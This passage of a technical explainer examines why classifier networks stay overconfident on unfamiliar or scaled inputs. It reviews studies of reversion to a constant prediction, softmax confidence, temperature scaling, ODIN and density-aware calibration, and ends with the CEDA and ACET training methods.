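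The pattern extended to text. A classifier of film reviews averaged only 62% confidence on product reviews. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text averaged 81% confidence on tweets, with an AUROC of 0.80. On blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper text, it averaged 93%, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

Hein and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. They tested each of their four ordinary networks on three or four unfamiliar image collections, and in all 15 cases the mean confidence was lower than on the test set. The digit network's mean confidence was 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on pictures of clothing and 0.492 on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. Its confidence fell as the images looked less like digits, whereas the theorem would suggest the opposite if "far" meant unfamiliar.

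### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, turned this observation into a hypothesis about where the predictions go. Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. Kang and colleagues call the output with the lowest average training loss the optimal constant solution:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

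where the $y_i$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For a classifier, this best constant guess assigns each class its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, every class gets 0.1, which is uniform confidence. The hypothesis is that predictions on high-dimensional inputs drift towards this constant as the inputs become less familiar.

When the classes are uneven, the drift toward a constant guess doesn't lead to low confidence. If 13% of the patients in a hospital's training data died, the best constant guess is an 87% chance of survival. A network that fell back on this guess would be 87% confident that a patient unlike any it had seen would survive.

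Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on shifted versions of the same tasks. The shifted data included noisy photographs, sketches of ImageNet classes, clip art in place of product photographs, and skin images from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The score was the average probability this classifier gave that the test examples came from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier couldn't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the constant. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

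Two features of the design limit the conclusions it supports. First, the original labels still applied in every test set, so the experiments concern improbable inputs, not inputs that differ in meaning. Second, for the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only misclassified examples in the shifted set to enlarge the shift. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data, so the Amazon results are weaker evidence than the rest.

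### Why the signal shrinks

Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias. Kang and colleagues argue that a trained network's weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, roughly those of the training features. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so the multiplication produces a shorter vector than it does for training features.

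In a toy example, a layer responds only to the first of two features. A familiar input with features (5, 0) produces a signal of 5. An unfamiliar input with features (1, 4.9) has almost the same length as a vector but produces a signal of only 1. If this happens at several layers, little of the input's signal reaches the last layer, and the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

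The researchers checked each step on a digit network with rotated digits and a CIFAR-10 network with noisy images. As the rotation or noise increased, the product of weights and features shrank in the later layers, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions that the next weight matrix responds to most. They also calculated that if the signal at a late layer were zero and only the biases remained, the network's output would be close to the best constant guess. They found the same trends in a larger ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions, and in small networks with and without normalisation layers.

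They also proved a result for a simplified setting, in which a ReLU network without biases learns to sort inputs into two classes and is trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the network is deep and wide enough, its weight matrices become nearly rank one, so each layer responds almost entirely to a single direction. When the features of unfamiliar inputs have only a small component along that direction at even one layer, the bound on the final output shrinks, down to a minimum that depends on the depth. The proof covers only inputs of length at most one, so it doesn't apply to the unlimited scaling in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

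A second result covers a version whose only bias is added at the end. This bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore matches the best constant guess only if those examples contain the two classes in the same proportions as the whole training set. The theory makes reversion to that guess plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

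### When the drift fails

Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to mislead a network, were one exception. Those that Kang and colleagues made for a digit classifier scored as more unfamiliar than ordinary digits, but the predictions on them were further from the constant, and their features were larger at every layer. This is likely because the attack searches for changes that line up with the weights, whereas unfamiliar images usually line up with them poorly.

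The other exception involved no attacker. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but moved away from it when they contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. With this noise, the features grew and the network predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, whether the signal shrinks depends on whether the unfamiliar input contains a pattern that the network has learned to respond to, and a measure of general unfamiliarity won't reveal that. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet characterise when the drift occurs.

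Where networks do fall back on a constant prediction, engineers can choose what it favours. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards, which were +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one gets an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. On four datasets, these networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and they received higher rewards than standard classifiers. The comparison somewhat favours these networks, because the standard classifiers had no confidence threshold below which they could abstain.

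*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports a parallel in language models, finding that when a model makes up an answer to an unfamiliar question, the answer tends to resemble the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its finetuning data. Changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", can change how the model answers unfamiliar questions.

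### How one network can do both

Shrinking signals and certainty under scaling are compatible. For any positive α, ReLU(αt) equals α ReLU(t). In a network without biases, every layer passes this factor on, so

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x).$$

Suppose such a network has two classes, and a familiar image produces a gap of 6 between the logits, for a confidence of 0.998. An unfamiliar image of the same size produces a gap of only 0.3, for a confidence of 0.574, which is close to a constant guess of one half. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by 10 raises the gap to 3 and the confidence to 0.953. Multiplying it by 23 raises the gap to 6.9 and the confidence to 0.999, so the network still approaches certainty in an unfamiliar direction, but more slowly as the input grows.

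Biases don't change the outcome. If $f_b$ is a ReLU network with biases $b$, then

$$f_b(\alpha x) = \alpha\, f_{b/\alpha}(x).$$

Scaling the input by α thus has the same effect as dividing every bias by α and multiplying the logits by α. The drift that Kang and colleagues observed requires the biases to outweigh the signal from the input, but their relative influence shrinks as α grows.

Rocha and colleagues also conclude that each result is correct in its own regime. They attribute the difference to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and the softmax, whose outputs are bounded. The softmax is a poor explanation, though, because a probability that can't exceed one can still reach 0.999, as the theorem predicts.

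Some kinds of normalisation are better candidates. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, is not one of them, because it multiplies and shifts each feature by fixed numbers after training, so the theorem still applies. Layer normalisation rescales each input's features to a standard mean and spread. If no biases come before it, it gives the same output for x and αx, so the confidence stops changing with α. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer of this kind keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, if the network is trained to convergence on squared error. In their tests with small networks, the plain ReLU version continued the trend at the edge of the data, while versions with layer normalisation soon levelled off. In a classifier, the confidence could still settle just below one, as with tanh units.

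### Why softmax confidence works as well as it does

In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why softmax confidence helps detect unfamiliar inputs, even though researchers often say it carries no information about them. It achieves an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99 on standard image tests, and methods designed to measure uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. The paper uses "far" to mean unfamiliar images with valid pixel values, and contrasts these with the scaled inputs of the theorem.

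Pearce and colleagues find part of the answer in the last layer, which has one weight vector per class. In trained networks, these vectors have similar lengths and point in evenly spread directions, which leaves a large region of low confidence between the classes. To test whether this arrangement matters, they fixed the last layer's weights in various positions and trained the rest of a small network on three digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained weights had a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing.

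The rest of their answer is that a deep network filters out whatever doesn't help to distinguish its classes. Unfamiliar images mostly lack the features that it detects, or contain them in unusual combinations. The final feature vector is then shorter, or doesn't line up with any class. For K evenly spread classes, Pearce and colleagues summarise the effect in a formula that assumes the features line up equally badly with all the classes except the predicted one:

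$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left[-r\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + c\right)\right]}.$$

Here r is the length of the feature vector, and c is the cosine of the angle between it and the nearest class's weight vector, so c = 1 means perfect alignment. With ten classes, a familiar image with r = 10 and c = 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.9996, while an unfamiliar one with r = 4 and c = 0.4 gets 0.46. If scaling the unfamiliar image makes its features five times as long, r becomes 20 and the confidence rises to 0.9997, even though c is still 0.4.

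The length r acts as the inverse of the temperature T in temperature scaling, so halving r has the same effect as doubling T. A network that produces shorter features for an unfamiliar image than for familiar ones is in effect applying a higher temperature to it. Scaling up the input lowers this temperature again.

Pearce and colleagues also looked for the filtering effect across the whole input space of a digit network. They shrank the digits to 9 × 9 pixels, each either black or white, and fed the network more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all looked somewhat like digits. But this was a judgement by eye, and the sample was a tiny fraction of the $2^{81}$ possible patterns.

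Softmax confidence can fail because of extrapolation, where an unfamiliar image lands in a region of even higher confidence than the training images, or because of feature overlap, where the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same final features. To estimate the share of each, Pearce and colleagues compared a softmax-based score with a detector that measured how densely training features surrounded a given point. They trained networks on each of five image datasets in turn, using the other four as OOD data. They attributed the density detector's improvement over the softmax score to extrapolation and its remaining errors to overlap. On average, extrapolation lowered AUROC by 4.2 points and overlap lowered it by 7.4.

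Results varied widely around the averages. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, extrapolation accounted for a loss of 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5. For CIFAR-100, extrapolation accounted for 2.0 and overlap for 17.5. The method counts familiar but ambiguous images as extrapolation and every flaw in the density detector as overlap, which biases the comparison in an uncertain direction. Still, the behaviour the theorem describes is clearly not the only source of overconfidence on these tests, and it is the smaller source for the harder datasets.

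### Newer tests

Recent measurements support the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that familiar images tend to have a larger top logit and a wider gap between it and the rest, both in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and in two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *DAVIS* (2026), which proposes a detector based on activations inside the network, finds that their mean, maximum and spread are higher for familiar inputs in most feature dimensions. Both findings are about averages, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs can still overlap a great deal.

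Li and colleagues tested logit-based detectors on 14 ImageNet classifiers, including recent transformer and convolutional designs. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average (a measure called FPR95). On pictures of striped textures, they did no better than chance.

Li and colleagues point out that a network trained only to tell trucks from cars need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both. If the dog has some feature that separates trucks from cars, the network may confidently classify it as a truck. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distance between features scored an AUROC of 0.537. Filtering, which lowers the network's confidence on a shoe, makes dogs harder to detect here because it discards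 the differences between dogs and cats and keeps what they share.

A network can also have low confidence on inputs close to its training data. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects but carry a single label, so networks rightly give low confidence to any one label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with images of unseen classes, the AUROC was about 0.6. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this ambiguity. They conclude that uncertainty about the label is a different quantity from uncertainty about where the input came from. That seems right in principle, although the earlier results show that the two often go together in practice.

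### Inputs without an upper limit

Outside photography, scaled inputs can be a practical concern. Bank transfers, event counts, raw sensor readings and laboratory results have no natural maximum, or one far above their usual range, and a ratio can become enormous when its denominator is close to zero. Unit errors can also scale an input. A reading of creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is about 88 times larger in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre. If a network was trained on readings in milligrams per decilitre, with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1, a healthy patient's reading of 1 becomes 88.4 in the wrong unit, 87 standard deviations above the mean.

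Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, tested errors of this kind on intensive-care records from American hospitals. Their models used 588 features from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. To imitate corrupted data, the researchers picked one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They repeated this 100 times for each model and factor, and measured how well the model's uncertainty separated the corrupted records from the originals.

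For most models, including a network recalibrated with temperature scaling, the AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended well below 0.5. These models were more certain about corrupted records than about genuine ones, so their uncertainty was misleading as a warning. The exceptions were two Bayesian methods and two models that estimate how typical a record is but don't predict deaths. One of the Bayesian methods was much worse at predicting deaths than the ordinary network, with an AUROC on that task of about 0.62 compared with about 0.85.

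Ulmer and colleagues also removed whole groups of patients from the training data, by age, ethnicity, sex, type of admission or diagnosis, and checked whether the models would flag them as new. No model reliably flagged any group except newborns, who differed most from the other patients. This was true even of the models that had detected the corrupted records. Most of the patients in these groups had no values as extreme as those produced by multiplying by 10,000, so the theorem has little to do with this failure.

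Architecture seems to matter for scaled records too. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) repeats the single-feature test on intensive-care and diabetes data. Citing earlier experiments, it treats transformers for tabular data as only marginally overconfident. Transformers usually contain layer normalisation, which may partly explain this.

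Scaled inputs are also the easiest to catch without running the network. Pearce and colleagues call it trivial to check whether pixel values are within bounds, and a hospital can likewise reject a creatinine value that no living patient could have. These checks would stop most values multiplied by 10,000, but they can't flag a patient whose measurements are each ordinary on their own.

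## Why recalibrating the outputs does not help

A hospital that can't retrain its network can still change how it converts the logits into a confidence. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T. For the scaled inputs of the theorem, the confidence still approaches certainty, but more slowly as the inputs grow.

### One temperature for every input

Once a ray has entered its last linear region, the winning class leads every rival by at least αm − c, where m is the smallest difference in slope and c is the largest head start of any rival. Dividing the logits by T also divides this lead by T. The recalibrated network is therefore sure to reach a confidence of 1 − ε once the ray is in that region and

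$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{c + T\ln\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon}}{m}.$$

If c is zero, T multiplies the α that the original network needed. The right-hand side is finite for every T, so the limit is still one.

In the two-input example, the gap between the logits along the ray through (2, 1) equals α. At α = 10, a temperature of 2 halves the gap to 5 and lowers the confidence from 0.99995 to 0.993. With this temperature, the network reaches 99.9% confidence at α = 13.8 instead of 6.91. With a temperature of 1,000, it still reaches 99.9%, at α = 6,907.

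T would have to grow at least in proportion to α to keep the confidence below some level along the whole ray. But engineers fit T once, on held-out data that resemble the training data, and those data don't indicate how large α might become.

With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't improve detection either. The confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, where g is the gap between the logits, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every T. Changing T therefore doesn't change the order of the inputs, and the AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order. Suppose a clinic accepts diagnoses at a confidence of 0.9 or more. This requires a gap of 2.2 at T = 1 and 4.4 at T = 2. At T = 2 the clinic sends more patients to a doctor, but it still accepts a scaled record with a gap of 10.

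With more than two classes, changing the temperature can reorder ordinary inputs. But at any temperature, a scaled input's confidence approaches one as α grows, while any given familiar input's confidence stays below one. The scaled input therefore eventually ranks higher, and the AUROC for telling familiar inputs from scaled ones tends to zero, which is much worse than guessing. Ulmer and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect when they multiplied hospital measurements by up to 10,000.

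Hein and colleagues note that a reject option fails for the same reason. This option lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, but its confidence on a scaled input is high.

### Offsets, matrices and staircases

Other recalibration methods have more parameters. For two classes, Platt scaling multiplies the gap between the logits by one fitted number and adds another. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling also mixes the logits of different classes.

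All of these are affine maps, and a ReLU network followed by an affine map is a ReLU network with a different last layer. The theorem therefore applies to the recalibrated network, unless the map makes two rows of its matrix V equal. A matrix of zeros would do that, but it would also discard everything the network had computed.

The extra parameters can change which class the network becomes certain of. If vector scaling multiplies the two logits of the example by 1 and 3, the logits at (20, 10) become 20 and 30. The network's confidence is still 0.99995, but now in class 2.

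Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence that falls in a bin with the share of that bin's held-out predictions that were correct. In the invented test set of 20 predictions used earlier to calculate the ECE, the three bins would get the values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. As α grows, a scaled input ends up in the top bin, and its confidence then stays at 0.8.

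That prevents certainty, but the scaled input still ties for the highest confidence. Any threshold that accepts the familiar inputs in the top bin also accepts the scaled input. Of the 20 familiar predictions, half tie with it and half score lower, so the AUROC is 0.25 if each tie counts as half a win. Scaled inputs could rank lower if, by chance, the top bin had a lower accuracy than the bin below it.

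Isotonic regression rules out that accident because it fits a step function that never decreases as the original confidence increases. The data determine where the steps fall, so if the most confident held-out prediction is correct and no wrong prediction ties with it, the top step is exactly 1. A scaled input then gets a confidence of 1 at some finite α, whereas the original softmax only approaches 1.

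### ODIN and very high temperatures

ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, combines temperatures of up to 1,000 with a small change to the input. They used temperature to rank inputs better, not to calibrate the outputs, and a high temperature can improve the ranking when there are three or more classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that calibration needs a much lower temperature.

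At T = 1, the confidence depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and its closest rival. At a very high T, every rival counts about equally. To first order, the confidence is then

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K^2}\cdot\frac{U}{T},$$

where U is the average gap between the top logit and the others. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for truck, while an unfamiliar image produces 2, 0 and 0. At T = 1, the dog gets a confidence of 0.731 and the unfamiliar image gets 0.787. At T = 10 the order reverses, with 0.440 for the dog and 0.379 for the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues show a real dog photograph with this pattern, where the output for "dog" is close to the one for "cat" but far above those for vehicles.

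None of this helps with scaled inputs, because U also grows linearly once a ray enters its last region. ODIN scores inputs with a larger U as more familiar, so it ranks an input that is scaled up far enough above every familiar one.

The change to the input doesn't alter this. ODIN moves every pixel by a small amount ε, at most 0.004, in the direction that raises the confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big),$$

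where S is the confidence at temperature T. In the two-input example, this moves (20, 10) to (20.004, 9.996) and widens the gap from 10 to 10.008. The familiar input (2, 1) goes from a gap of 1 to 1.008. In any last region, the step adds at most a fixed amount to a gap, while scaling adds an unlimited amount.

ODIN misses scaled inputs because the gaps between the logits grow as the input is scaled up. Hein and colleagues argue that it must miss them in particular because it moves inputs in the direction of increasing confidence. That is a weak reason by itself. ODIN raises the confidence of all inputs, and it works because familiar images tend to gain more than unfamiliar ones, as *Generalized ODIN* (2020) also notes.

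ODIN can be very effective on images with valid pixel values. One network trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 95.4% of clipped Gaussian noise images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. With ODIN, it accepted 0.2%. ODIN did much worse when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. When Liang and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 80 of the 100 classes and tested it on the other 20, ODIN only lowered the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 84.1% to 81.1%, again with 95% of familiar images accepted.

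### Distrusting large gaps

Hein and colleagues also claim their theorem implies that techniques operating on a classifier's output can't identify scaled inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD). Their proof doesn't establish a claim this broad.

A rule can record M, the largest lead of the top logit over the runner-up on the held-out images, and flag any new input with a larger lead. Along almost every ray, the growing lead that makes the softmax certain also triggers this rule. In the last region the lead is at least αm − c, so the rule flags every input there with α > (M + c)/m. If the held-out leads in the two-input example go up to 5, the rule flags every point on the ray through (2, 1) beyond α = 5.

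The rule would rarely raise a false alarm. If M comes from n held-out images and the new image comes from the same distribution, the chance that the new image has the largest lead is at most 1 in n + 1. With 5,000 held-out images, that is at most 0.02%.

Recalibration needs access to the logits or to very precise probabilities. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit leads the others by more than about 17. A system that reports only the confidence would give the same number for a lead of 20 as for a lead of 2,000.

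The proof covers only recalibration methods that never lower the confidence when the top class's lead over every other class widens. Once an input has been scaled up so far that its leads are all larger than any on the held-out images, such a method must give it at least as much confidence as it gives any of those images. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Platt scaling with a positive multiplier are all methods of this kind. The proof does not cover methods that lower the confidence when the lead is very large.

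Existing output-only methods don't necessarily use this freedom. Roschewitz and colleagues tested energy-based calibration, which computes a separate temperature for each input from the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits. It could in principle assign a high temperature to very large logits. But it is fitted on familiar images and a set of unrelated ones, which usually have smaller logits. The fitted temperature would therefore probably fall as the logits grow, whereas scaled inputs need it to rise.

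A limit on the gap also misses unfamiliar images over a wide range of scales. Suppose familiar images have gaps of up to 8, and the limit is set there. The unfamiliar image in the earlier example of a network without biases had a gap of 0.3. Scaling it by 26 gives a gap of 7.8, which is within the familiar range, and a confidence of 0.9996. The rule flags the image only when the scaling factor α exceeds 26.7.

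Unscaled images can have ordinary logits too. If a network discards the differences between dogs and cats, and so gives both the same logits, no function of the logits can distinguish them.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied a similar case. They trained networks to sort photographs into broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", then tested them on kinds of dog or fungus missing from the training data. On their largest dataset, which has 25 categories from ImageNet, the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

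When Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise visibly damaged familiar images just enough to cause the same loss of accuracy, confidence dropped by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 for the unseen kinds. The network's confidence responded more to poor image quality than to an unfamiliar breed in a clear photograph. They write that a score computed from the outputs can only flag inputs on which the model already has low confidence.

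### Recalibration under milder shifts

The theorem is about inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, while the inputs to most deployed networks shift less. Ovadia and colleagues ran the largest early test of recalibration under these smaller shifts. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, including blur and noise, at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. In an advertising dataset of 37 million examples, used to predict clicks, they replaced a growing share of the category labels in the input with random ones. They always fitted the temperature on undistorted validation data.

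For comparison, they trained ensembles of ten networks, each from a different random starting point, and combined the networks' predictions. The table gives the ECE across all the shifted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the shifted versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Data | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
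| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On the images, temperature scaling removed about 60% of the median error on CIFAR-10, so recalibration can still reduce error away from the training data, despite the theorem. The benefit shrank as the distortions became worse. Temperature scaling did about as well as ensembles under mild distortion, but ensembles did better under stronger distortion. On the advertising data, temperature scaling was worse than no recalibration.

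Ovadia and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers. Temperature scaling produced the most spread-out probabilities of all the methods on these images. But a temperature above 1 spreads out the probabilities on familiar images as well, so this result doesn't show that the network distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

Later studies have found the same limits in newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models for geospatial data on images with added cloud. At the third level of cloud, temperature scaling barely changed one model's ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403. By the fourth level, scaling made the ECE worse, although it still improved the negative log-likelihood at the fifth. According to the paper, this happens because T comes only from clean images and so can't correct for a shift they don't contain.

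Recalibration can do more harm when the original network is too cautious. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image models with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling worked very well on those photographs, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. On heavily corrupted images, it made calibration worse. It raised the ECE of EVA, another recent model, by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth.

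The likely reason is that correcting underconfidence takes a temperature below 1, which raises the confidence on every input. Shifted images tend to make a network more confident relative to its accuracy. EVA's original underconfidence probably offset part of this effect, and recalibration removed that offset. A temperature below 1 also makes the network approach the certainty described by the theorem at a smaller α. With T = 0.5, the two-input example reaches 99.9% at α = 3.45 instead of 6.91.

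Recalibration still helped two of the older models, ResNet and ViT, on both of the naturally shifted test sets that Hekler and colleagues used. Whether recalibration makes a network safer on shifted data therefore depends on which way the temperature moved and how far the data have shifted.

Su and colleagues found that recalibrating on familiar kinds of animal and object narrowed the calibration gap between familiar and unseen kinds but didn't close it. The confidence scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets. Recalibration that changes the scores without changing their order can't fix this.

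Another approach is to give more weight to the held-out examples that look most like the new data. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this can work only if a given input has the same label probabilities in both settings and the held-out data covers every kind of input that occurs in the new data. Scaled inputs violate the second condition. If no held-out record has a creatinine value near 88, there are no similar records to give more weight to.

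### A temperature for each input

Since no single temperature T suits both familiar and distant inputs, some methods let it vary. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) lists several. Some train a second model to predict the right temperature, using artificially altered images or data from additional known sources. Others measure how many training examples have features similar to the input's. According to the paper, these methods often require extra computation or assumptions.

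Varying the temperature between inputs isn't enough by itself. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. Methods that learn a separate temperature for each node, but only from data like the training data, fail under distribution shift in the same way as ordinary temperature scaling.

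Density-aware calibration brings in information about distance. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, divide the logits of an input x by

$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x).$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the distance, in layer l, from the features of x to those of its k-th nearest training example. For CIFAR-10, k is 50. The weights $w_l$ can't be negative, so a larger distance never lowers the divisor. Tomani and colleagues fit the weights on the same kind of held-out data used to fit a temperature, without any OOD examples.

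For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the ECE averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption was 34.4% without recalibration, 11.5% with temperature scaling, and 6.5% with temperature scaling and density-aware calibration combined. That was among the largest gains. For another CIFAR-100 network, adding density-aware calibration only reduced this average from 8.80% to 8.77%.

The fitted weights were concentrated on a few layers, and the logit layer was never one of them. The hidden layers evidently contain information about an input's unfamiliarity that is missing from the logits, or at least harder to extract from them.

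The gains in detection were small. When Tomani and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with objects from 200 unseen classes, adding the method raised the AUROC from 0.849 with temperature scaling alone to 0.855. Roschewitz and colleagues later tried the method on realistic shifts. It helped considerably on mammograms from a different scanner, made calibration worse for some combinations on tissue images with different staining, and had little effect on several other datasets.

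The best strategy tested for single models was to add unrelated images to the calibration data. With these images added, ordinary temperature scaling worked at least as well as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data. But temperature scaling still divides the logits for every input by the same number, so with two classes it can't change how inputs rank by confidence.

The theorem also applies to density-aware calibration, because Tomani and colleagues normalise the features before comparing them. Two feature vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the divisor, which acts as a temperature, has a maximum. If this maximum is 5 in the two-input example, the confidence is at least 88.1% at α = 10 and reaches 99.9% by α = 34.5.

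Without normalisation, the distance between a scaled input's features and the training features would grow in proportion to α in any layer where the features keep changing. With a positive weight on such a layer, the divisor would grow at the same rate as the gap between the logits, and the confidence would level off below one. Normalised distances may well be more useful for ordinary images, but they discard the one quantity that grows without limit.

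### Post-hoc and output-only methods

Density-aware calibration and ODIN are both post-hoc, meaning that engineers apply them after training, but they need information beyond the logits. Density-aware calibration uses the hidden layers, and ODIN uses the gradient of the confidence with respect to the input. The results for temperature scaling therefore don't show that every repair has to happen during training.

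*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) describes a way to reduce overconfidence without retraining. The method, called the last-layer Laplace approximation, replaces the last-layer weights of a trained two-class network with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values. Averaging over this distribution keeps the confidence on scaled inputs below a limit less than one. In a toy example comparing this method with temperature scaling, the temperature-scaled network stays overconfident.

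| Method | Post-hoc | Output-only | Effect on a two-class network as α grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | yes | yes | confidence tends to one |
| Limit on the gap | yes | yes | flags the input |
| ODIN | yes | no | score keeps rising |
| Density-aware calibration | yes | no | confidence tends to one |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | yes | no | confidence stays below a limit |

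A method can therefore catch scaled inputs without access to the inside of the network, and a method that has this access may still fail to prevent certainty. To correct the confidence itself, a method needs to divide the logits by a number that grows as fast as the gap between them.

The Laplace approximation keeps the network's architecture and trained weights but changes how the network computes its probabilities from them. A later paper, also co-authored by Hein, thus showed that Hein and colleagues' earlier conclusion, that only a change of architecture could solve the problem, was too strong.

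## Training the network to be unsure on noise

An image's pixel values can't be scaled up without limit, so an image classifier only has to behave sensibly on valid ones. Hein and colleagues therefore proposed two training methods alongside their theorem. Both train a network to classify ordinary images and to assign equal probability to every class when the image is noise.

### CEDA: noise in every batch

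The simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a penalty for confidence on noise to the ordinary training loss:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\big[L_{out}(Z)\big], \qquad L_{out}(z) = \max_{k}\,\log p_k(z).$$

The first term is the usual negative log-likelihood on the N labelled training images. In the second term, Z is a random noise image, and the penalty $L_{out}$ is the logarithm of the network's confidence on it. The penalty is 0 when the network is certain and −ln K when it gives all K classes equal probability, which is −2.30 for ten classes.

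Hein and colleagues make half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, and the other half by choosing pixel values uniformly at random. They blur both kinds using a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation between 1 and 2.5, which turns fine static into smooth blotches. Blurring lowers the contrast, so they stretch the values back to the full range from 0 to 1. They set λ to 1, so each batch contains equal numbers of training images and noise images.

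### ACET: the worst image nearby

CEDA only penalises confidence at the noise images it happens to draw. A network could be unsure about every one of them and still be certain a short distance away. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) replaces each noise image with the most confident image in a small ball around it:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \le 0.3} L_{out}(u)\Big].$$

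The condition under the maximum allows u to differ from Z by at most 0.3 in each pixel. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so ACET searches for it step by step, starting from the noise image. At each step, it computes which change to the pixels would raise the confidence, takes a step of size 0.0075 in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than 0.3 from its starting value. After 40 steps, just enough for a pixel to move the full 0.3, the network trains on the resulting image.

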